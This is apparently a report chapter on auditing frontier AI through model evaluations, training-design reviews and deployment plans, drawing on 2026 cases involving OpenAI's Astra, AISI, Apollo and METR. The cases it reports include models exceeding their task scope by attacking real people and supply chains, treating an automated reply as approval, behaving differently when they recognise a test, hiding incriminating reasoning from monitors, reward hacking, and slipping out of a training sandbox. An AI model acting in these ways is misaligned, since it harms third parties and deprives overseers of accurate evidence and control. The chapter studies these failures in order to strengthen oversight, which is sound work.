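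OpenAI's test makes Astra look far better behaved than Sol, while AISI's makes it look far worse. Skill may explain part of the difference, because supply-chain attacks are hard to finish and an equally willing but less able model would complete fewer of them. AISI's measure therefore mixes propensity with capability. The temptations also differed, since OpenAI planted two services and AISI simulated a whole internet. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who saw only one could not tell that the other test points to a different model as more likely to exceed its instructions.

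Instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI reports that AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when the rules more explicitly forbade it. The first figure is 12%, well below the 29.2% that AISI published later in September. AISI made the simulation more realistic after earlier tests, which may account for some of the gap. Two in 500 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%, and the uncertainty is wider than that because five runs of one scenario are not independent trials.

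In every run that AISI examined as most likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of its task, so it was not simply unaware of the rules. It often asked for permission before acting, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

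These percentages are not estimates of how often Astra would attack somebody in everyday use. Suppose, for illustration, that one use in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios and Astra behaved as it did there. It would complete about 29 attacks per million uses, before subtracting any that OpenAI's safeguards stopped. A random sample of 300 uses would have a 97% chance of containing no such situation, so a developer could check that sample and correctly report that it found no attacks.

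### When the model recognises the test

The second assumption, that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use, fails if the system can tell when it is being tested and changes its behavior as a result. AISI calls this evaluation awareness and regards it as a key problem for alignment testing.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of those actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced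 it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness had produced part of the improvement.

The problem had grown a year later, when Apollo tested Astra for three days in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Transformer adds that Astra may recognise evaluations even more often than these figures show, because it puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors did.

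The 3/n formula shows roughly how much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence. Suppose a model recognises half of 300 tests and would behave well in those regardless. Only 150 runs then bear on how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour doubles from 1% to 2%. Testers could accept that looser bound if they knew which runs to discard, but they can identify only those in which the model mentions the test. If it silently recognises the test in all the remaining runs, their clean record puts no limit on how often it would misbehave when it believes the situation is real.

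OpenAI did a check of this kind on its Codex simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, close to the 53% for the whole set. This makes it less likely that awareness stated in the reasoning explains the improvement, but it doesn't rule out an effect from unstated awareness. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real trajectory from a pair of one real and one simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

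Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Astra frequently considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think no real people were there, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. The July incident is a reason not to be very reassured by this, because a model that feels free to do harm whenever it thinks a situation is fake can hurt real people when it is mistaken. Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was attacking as "personas", and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) took as a core hypothesis that the model believed they were part of the simulation.

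### Written reasoning and internal representations

When a model's behaviour alone is ambiguous, an auditor can read its chain of thought. If a model does badly on a safety research task, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the skill or held back on purpose, and only its reasoning might reveal which. AISI got a hypothesis it could investigate from the word "personas" in Mythos 5's reasoning, whereas a list of the model's commands would have shown only the attack.

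This evidence is useful as long as the reasoning reflects what drives the model, and nothing guarantees that it will. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

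Astra can also do more without writing out any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to sell the model with reasoning switched off, but an auditor learns less from a chain of thought when the model can do the task without it.

These changes make it harder to assess OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes less about its misbehaviour could be flagged less often without misbehaving less. The honeypot result is less affected, since an attack on a server is visible in the model's actions. OpenAI itself concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

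Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside the network, is the main candidate for evaluating a system's internal workings. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can collect activations from cases with known answers, such as honest and dishonest statements, fit a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell the two apart, and apply it to new cases. They can also change the activations as the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes, which gives better evidence than a correlation that a representation matters.

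An auditor could use these methods to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If a probe detects a representation of "this is a test" in runs where the model never wrote that it was being tested, those runs should count for less. If suppressing the representation makes the model behave worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

A probe learns from examples, and researchers have few confirmed cases of a model scheming of its own accord. They mostly work with deception that they have prompted or trained into a model, and a probe trained on those examples may miss deception that arises naturally. It may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception, such as a certain style of writing. If a probe detects nothing, that therefore doesn't prove the model isn't deceptive, just as a failed capability test doesn't prove the model lacks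 the capability.

As of 2026, interpretability can give auditors leads and a second line of evidence. For instance, teams with access to a model's internals took part in an experiment in which auditors uncovered an objective that researchers had planted. But auditors cannot use interpretability to certify that a model has no dangerous tendencies. OpenAI still lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, and its production monitor reads Astra's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. OpenAI's published alignment results for Astra also come from behaviour and written reasoning.

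### From one attempt to many

Apollo Research's main argument for investing in these tests, despite their uncertainty, is that they help safety research progress. Without good evaluations, a developer may release a misaligned system without realising it. If the system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the first attempt at aligning it has to succeed, because there may be no second. Good evaluations let the developer catch the problem during training or before release, change something, and try again. Apollo Research describes this as converting alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one.

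A reliable test would also help researchers improve their training methods. If it showed that a model had become less deceptive after they applied a new method, they would have evidence that the method works. Engineers improve most technologies by this kind of trial and error. Even an imperfect test would help if it caught some misaligned systems.

The argument requires detection before irreversible harm. Testing at the end of training is too late if the system can escape or do serious damage before then, so Apollo assumes a safe environment for development. The July incidents cast doubt on this assumption because both began inside evaluations. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted against real people. The argument also fails if capabilities jump so suddenly that a new system can deceive every available test at once.

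Developers must also avoid training a model to pass a particular evaluation, because a pass would then no longer indicate how the model behaves elsewhere. Keeping only the versions that pass can have the same effect. Apollo proposes that auditors keep some tests secret and use them rarely, since even a secret test loses value if developers repeatedly adjust their systems in response to its results. This is in tension with the many-attempts argument, which depends on developers learning from each failure. Auditors can reduce the tension by telling a developer what kind of problem they found without sharing the test.

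The dispute over Astra is partly about whether this condition held. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's improvement is largest on tests close to known failures. On the honeypot, the attack rate fell from 55.4% to zero, but in simulated workplaces the post puts the difference between the models at only two to three times. It argues that OpenAI has been fixing failures one by one without removing their common cause.

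The evidence is mixed. The workplace figure matches OpenAI's results when the model also had a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. Without the policy, bad outcomes fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% to 3.4%. OpenAI also says it did not build training environments to target the honeypot, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. In one of two further tests that OpenAI built only after training had finished, Sol tried to get round warnings such as "access denied" in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. At least some of the improvement therefore carried over to a test that OpenAI could not have trained on. AISI's supply-chain result is the strongest evidence for the critics, because an outside tester varied the situation and the newer model did worse.

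Astra's development followed the pattern Apollo hoped for, in which people find a failure, build a test for it and try again. But they found the failure when agents attacked Hugging Face and strangers on the internet. They could try again because the damage was limited, and with a more capable system they might not have had that chance. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that past incidents are a valuable guide to what to test, and that finding failures that no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

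## Audits of training design

An auditor of training design reviews the developer's plan for a training run, before there is a system to test, and assesses whether the run should go ahead and on what conditions. If the audit prevents a dangerous run, nobody has to contain or withhold the system it would have produced. Apollo Research treats this as the main way such audits reduce risk. It also hopes they will make safety central to a developer's work, so that it is no longer an afterthought to capability.

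### What the plan covers

A training plan covers the data, the model's architecture, the algorithms, the amount of computation and the order of the training phases. It should also set out what the system can interact with while it learns, when the developer will test it, and which results would stop the run. METR compared several developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically planned tests during training as well as before and after deployment. An auditor can check that a plan specifies when those tests will happen and names someone who must act on the results.

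In pretraining, the model learns by predicting text, so the auditor mainly needs to know what the text contains. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader gives full marks to a program that passes its tests by tampering with them, training teaches the model to tamper. Researchers call this reward hacking. An auditor of an RL run therefore has to look for loopholes in the tasks and graders. Sharkey and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for RL because it may produce more dangerous systems than other methods do.

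A fixed dataset is complete before training starts, so an auditor can review it once. When a model learns through interaction, its own actions generate the data, so reviewers have to keep checking as new data arrive. If a developer alternates between collecting interactions and retraining on them, Sharkey and colleagues want a review before each round.

A model that learns through interaction can affect the world during training, so developers try to run RL tasks in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. This isolation can fail. On 20 September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run got limited internet access through a gap in the network's settings, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access.

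### Effective compute

The plan's compute figure can be misleading by itself because algorithms improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to an earlier method. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute has an efficiency of 3. If a developer plans to use 4 times the compute of its last model and an algorithm 3 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 12. However, if the law required approval only for runs with more than 5 times the raw compute of the previous model, this developer would not need it.

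Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless think effective compute is too hard to measure for regulators to use directly. Researchers have no agreed measure of algorithmic progress, and an algorithm that cuts computation by two thirds in a small run may save more or less in a large one. Sharkey and colleagues expect regulators to rely on raw compute and a separate indicator of algorithmic progress. They suggest that auditors track algorithmic progress, because auditors could combine access to frontier systems with technical skill and independence.

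On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to help set capability thresholds. Under the scheme described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on these thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond them. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. More compute and better algorithms both lower perplexity, so the measure would reflect the twelvefold increase however the developer achieved it.

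OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An auditor with access to several companies' models could solve part of this problem by scoring them all on the same secret set of texts. The scores would still be an incomplete measure of danger. Developers can forecast a planned model's perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, but the forecast does not show which dangerous abilities the model will have.

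### Approval, and smaller models first

Sharkey and colleagues want developers to register training runs that use a lot of effective compute or give a capable system large affordances, and to get approval before starting them. The developer, the auditor and the regulator would each assess the risk, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision.

The developer would also have to publish or show auditors its alignment plan, which is its overall strategy for making its systems do what people intend. A single training run may look acceptable even if the developer does not know how it will control its next, more capable system. An auditor could ask what evidence would show that the developer's methods had stopped working, and what the developer would do then.

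Approving a training run in advance involves some guesswork, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a given amount of training will produce. Sharkey and colleagues therefore propose scaling up in smaller steps, with reviewers looking at test results from a slightly smaller system before approving a large run.

It is difficult to choose how much smaller the intervals between tests should be. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The post infers that a system's risks could change over a threefold increase or less. When the post appeared, Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI at every doubling. In the twelvefold example, a developer would stop to test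 at 2, 4 and 8 times the old level under the doubling rule, but only at 4 times under the fourfold rule. If it mistakenly applied the fourfold rule to raw compute, it would not stop until the run was over.

Testing more often makes surprises less likely, but a model could still gain an ability between tests, or the tests could miss it. The plan therefore has to include containment and a way to stop the run, even if the smaller models looked safe.

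### Filtering the data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from gaining particular abilities by controlling its training data. Sharkey and colleagues suggest removing text about making illicit substances, and perhaps text about cybersecurity, to make it harder for a system to copy itself off the developer's computers. Jailbreaks, which users employ to get around a model's refusals, cannot recover knowledge that the model never acquired.

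O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and used a multi-stage filter to remove text about dual-use biology from the training data. Then, to imitate an attacker with a copy of the weights, they fine-tuned the models on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack. Existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed them by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

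The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts, for example from a search tool, so a developer who connects a filtered model to the internet restores access to part of what the filter removed. The study also used knowledge as a proxy for the ability to build a weapon, and it tested models far smaller than those at the frontier.

Generalisation also limits what filtering training data can achieve, and it may matter more in larger models. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a system might work out how to make a dangerous chemical from what it knows about similar, safe ones. Hacking looks even harder to filter out. A model that can find and fix software faults has learned much of what an attacker needs, and it can practise during RL without reading anything about attacks. Filtering is still worthwhile, because working something out is harder than learning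 it from a text. But an auditor cannot conclude from a clean dataset that the model will lack the dangerous ability.

It is also hard to show that a dataset is clean. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 100,000 dangerous ones and the filter catches 99% of them. The 1,000 that remain are about one document in a million, so an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have only a 1% chance of finding any. It would be better to plant known documents before filtering and count how many get through. If the filter caught all of 300 representative planted documents, the 3/n formula from the previous section would put its miss rate below about 1%, which could still leave 1,000 dangerous documents in this example.

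### Safety cases for training

An auditor reviewing a training run needs the developer to explain why the run is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting.

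Safety cases usually concern a product that already exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. A safety case for training has to cover a system that will change while the argument still applies. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

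The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, under which AI agents and people review the training tasks and the developer adjusts graders to penalise cheating. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model penalised for incriminating reasoning might learn to hide it. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and crossing a set threshold blocks further progress.

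*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how several people then review the decision to proceed. Someone looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check whether the safety case holds.

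An outside auditor could test most of these measures directly:

| Measure in the guidelines | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Review of tasks and graders | Read some of the highest-scoring attempts and see whether the model did the task or found a loophole |
| Blocking threshold for recognising tests | Confirm that the developer chose the threshold before seeing the results, then repeat the measurement on saved checkpoints |
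| Automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert | Set off a test alert, leave it unanswered and time how long the run continues |
| Tamper-proof records of what agents did | Try to alter a record, and look for activity that has no record |
| Dissent report and vetoes | Interview the dissenter and find out what happened to earlier objections |

The last check matters because everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. If nobody has ever vetoed a run, the auditor cannot tell from that alone whether every run was safe or the reviewers were reluctant to stop their colleagues.

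The guidelines also apply only to RL, so a developer could follow all of them and still pretrain a much larger model without arguing that doing so was safe.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI published the guidelines after stopping some of its own training twice in two months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in August in RL on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI had just dealt with the Hugging Face incident and used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer while it trained and tested models at smaller scale, and restarted that run on 28 August.

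This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues recommend, except that OpenAI decided for itself when it had enough evidence. An auditor would want the developer to write down the required results before starting the smaller runs. Otherwise, a team waiting to start its largest run has a strong incentive to judge any results sufficient.

OpenAI also adopted a clearer stopping rule, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they cannot. IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI had a control that could stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.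 Nearly all of the possible delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do, so an auditor who tested only this control would learn little about how fast a run would stop.

The second stoppage followed the incident of 20 September and lasted 11 days. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, whereas the August pause covered only RL on models intended for deployment. A company can publicly announce a "pause" while much of its work continues, and an auditor could use the company's computing records to determine how much.

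Anthropic paused some RL in 2026 too, and separately delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the delay was independent of any security incidents. If so, the delay is a better example than the pause of what a training design audit should produce, because Anthropic decided on it before the training and without an accident to prompt it. But outsiders would need to see the original schedule and the reasons for changing it to know whether safety caused the delay.

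### Outside review so far

There seems to be no published case of an outsider auditing a frontier training run before it began, although a developer could have arranged one in confidence. The nearest examples come from agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run "to date", using checkpoints and records of what the model did, so the run had already started when the agreement was signed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

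Apollo Research is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. One claim the team will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The team can examine training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and Apollo will publish a report on its findings.

Reviews of this kind come too late to prevent the training of the system they examine, but they can change the training plan for the next one. If Apollo found that a set of tasks rewarded deception, OpenAI could remove those tasks from the plan for its next model. An auditor could easily check whether it had done so before training began.

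OpenAI's legal compliance arrangements do not fill the gap, because the company assesses models under them after the training decisions have been made. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in California and the European Union, provides for assessing catastrophic risks from models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

### Trade secrets and delay

Developers have a commercial reason to resist earlier review because training plans contain some of their most valuable secrets. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but not to model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to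 protect its intellectual property.

Secrecy also has a safety benefit. If a more efficient algorithm leaks, everyone with computers gains effective compute, including people who would misuse it. Sharkey and colleagues propose assessing the risks of research into more efficient algorithms before anyone publishes it.

An auditor who cannot see the architecture may miss the most important decision in a training plan. Mint reports that three OpenAI safety researchers had raised concerns inside the company about new architectures that might speed up progress while making systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026 after investigating whether they had leaked information about its model designs. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

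A developer could keep its designs confidential during an audit by letting a few auditors read them on its premises and publish only their conclusions. For example, the auditors might confirm that a new model still does its complex reasoning in text that a monitor can read, without describing how the model works. The public would then have to trust the auditors instead of the developer.

The other drawback is delay. OpenAI says its September stoppage put it at a competitive disadvantage, and estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. Apollo Research counts some delay as a benefit, because it gives safety researchers more time before more capable systems arrive. Delay helps only if they make progress in that time and a less careful rival does not take the lead. OpenAI proposes common standards so that companies can be cautious without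 falling behind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

The length of a review would matter even with common standards. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. If every major training run had to wait for a review as long as Apollo's four-month pilot, auditors would set the pace of development. They could shorten these reviews by examining a company's graders, monitoring and sandboxes continuously, so that they only had to review what had changed before each run. They would need to be working inside the company before it proposed the run.

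## Audits of deployment plans

After training a system, a developer must decide who may use it, what they may do with it, and when. Sharkey and colleagues treat deployment as a series of such decisions, each with its own risks. A developer might give a model to its own staff in March, to selected outside testers in April and to the public in June. The public might get only a chat window, while business customers can change the model's standing instructions, connect it to their own databases or fine-tune it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do all of this without asking the developer.

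A deployment auditor examines the plan before the developer carries it out. The auditor uses the results of system evaluations to judge what the system could do with the planned affordances and how much harm the planned safeguards would prevent. The auditor's conclusion depends on the plan as well as the model. If evaluations show that a model can find unknown flaws in software, an auditor might accept a plan to give it to a few security teams but object to a plan to sell it to the general public.

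The safeguards may include customer identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use the system. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that an advanced agent should need a person's permission to go online, spend money, run code or start new copies of itself.

An auditor has to attack these safeguards as well as read about them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. For certain kinds of malicious request, however, they found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An auditor can therefore rarely report that a safeguard is unbreakable. It is more useful to report how much work it takes to break, and to compare that with the skill and patience of the people the plan would give access to.

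### Releasing in stages

Sharkey and colleagues recommend a staged release, in which trusted researchers get the system first and the public gets it last. Auditors can then use evidence from each stage to assess the next. Tests cannot provide this evidence, because real users do things that testers did not think of. If something goes wrong at an early stage, fewer people are exposed to it.

Larger or longer stages can reveal rarer failures. Suppose a system does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. By the 3/n formula, users would have to give it about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would take 30 days. If the developer instead opened the system to the public after three days, and the public gave it a million tasks a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day.

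The wait is longer if the developer checks only some of the tasks. In its review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% coverage to close to 100%. With 10% coverage, the 30 days in the example would become 300. If the developer finds no problems in the first stage, that is weak evidence of safety unless the auditor knows how many tasks users ran and how many the developer checked.

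### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tried to match access to capability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 1 September the company announced that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so. In one evaluation, Astra had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

OpenAI released Astra's most dangerous functions separately from the rest of the product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first, followed by security defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general release began on 3 September with a limited set of business customers, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. According to Fortune (2026), the version for these users refuses advanced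 hacking tasks.

OpenAI announced the wider release on the same day it began the limited one, so the decision to expand doesn't seem to have depended on what the first customers experienced. The company also told Fortune that starting small would let it add computing capacity for a very large model. That is a sensible reason to stage a release, but a stage meant for adding capacity can end before anyone has learned much about safety. As with a training run, the developer should write down in advance which results would delay the next stage.

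OpenAI made the most important judgements itself. It decided that Astra met the threshold, then that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, and it chose who could have the restricted functions. Outside testers supplied evidence, but there seems to be no published conclusion from any of them on whether the plan as a whole was acceptable. AISI's supply-chain tests, for example, measured what Astra did with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. A deployment auditor would also need to know how many of those attacks the classifiers and monitors would have stopped.

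An auditor would have to match each safeguard to the threat it addresses. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stops tasks that look suspicious. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then review the action and let it continue. This protects a well-meaning user from a misbehaving model, but a criminal using the model for an attack would approve the action. OpenAI relies on trained refusals and separate classifiers to stop criminals, so the auditor would have to test those independently of the monitoring.

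OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and planned to keep adjusting them after launch. These adjustments are reasonable, because users have little patience for frequent interruptions, but they mean the system an auditor approves at launch may soon differ from the one people are using.

### When a finding goes out of date

An audit finding applies to a particular group of users and a particular configuration of the model, its standing instructions, tools, databases and filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as these change. The difference that develops between the tested configuration and the one in use is called configuration drift.

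Sharkey and colleagues want renewed auditing when a developer changes a system's affordances, instructions or databases. The checks in this table are examples of what an auditor could repeat:

| Change | Finding that may no longer hold | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, such as a web browser | The system cannot reach outside computers | Repeat the capability and scope tests with the tool connected |
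| A looser filter or monitor | Users cannot easily get forbidden help | Try old and new jailbreaks on the changed version |
| A new database or new instructions | The system lacks certain dangerous knowledge | Test abilities that the new material could teach |
| Fine-tuning for customers | The system refuses harmful requests | Fine-tune it as a hostile customer might, then test it again |
| A wider group of users | Few users have harmful intentions | Test the identity checks and revise the threat models |
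| Learning from live use | Any finding about the original weights | Keep testing as the weights change |

As with training data, an auditor can inspect a fixed database once but has to keep checking one that grows as the system works.

An audit can itself cause drift, because once the developer fixes a flaw the auditor found, the earlier results no longer describe the current system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the company says it addressed before release. OpenAI also says that its own external red-teaming, in which hired experts attack the system, showed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. The fix may well have worked, but the government's testers at AISI could not confirm it because they could not properly test the final version. The release schedule therefore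 needs time for a second round of tests.

Developers change their products too often for a full audit after each change. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when any of its assumptions stops being true. Major changes and serious incidents would trigger a new review, while automated monitoring would track smaller changes.

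An auditor could send the same few thousand test requests to the public product every day and compare the answers with those of the version it audited. This would quickly reveal a weakened filter. It would probably miss a change that affects only very long tasks or customers with special access, so the company would still have to report such changes to the auditor.

### Outside reviews so far

Some of the clearest examples of a finding that led to a fix come from government testers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The Center had early access to the product and tested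 it again after release.

AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same period and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. It had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to versions of the models that did not refuse requests. OpenAI changed its product and retrained some classifiers in response. Findings led directly to fixes in these cases because nobody at the company had a reason to want the flaws. A finding that called for delaying a product would be a harder test of whether a company acts on an audit.

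In its reviews of Anthropic, METR examined the company's written arguments that its models pose little risk and judged whether the evidence supported them. The first argument concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk was very low, though not quite negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025.

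For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, an internal review of it and samples of test data, and they asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. They also planned interviews to check whether employees' accounts matched the company's answers, but interviewed only one person.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on what its models wrote in their chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and corrected the claim. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning, and Anthropic's case relied partly on its models being unable to do this. Anthropic revised parts of the report, and by the final version METR's list of issues had shrunk from 23 to 12. METR still thought that Claude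 Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad aims without writing about them, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main objections were that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and that Anthropic had little convincing evidence of the limits of what the model could do.

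The main evidence of those limits was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none believed the model, with better tools and scaffolding, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. However, three had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

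METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence about the model, but a deployment audit has to reach its conclusion before release, so that the public isn't exposed to a dangerous model while reviewers are still assessing it.

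In May 2026, METR was more critical of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported such automation, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

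METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, while its confidence in the company's reasoning declined. None of the reviews determined whether a release went ahead, but they improved the published arguments and identified the kinds of evidence Anthropic would need for stronger models. That need had become urgent by the time METR published the third review, because Anthropic had already announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the review does not apply to that model.

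### Use inside the company

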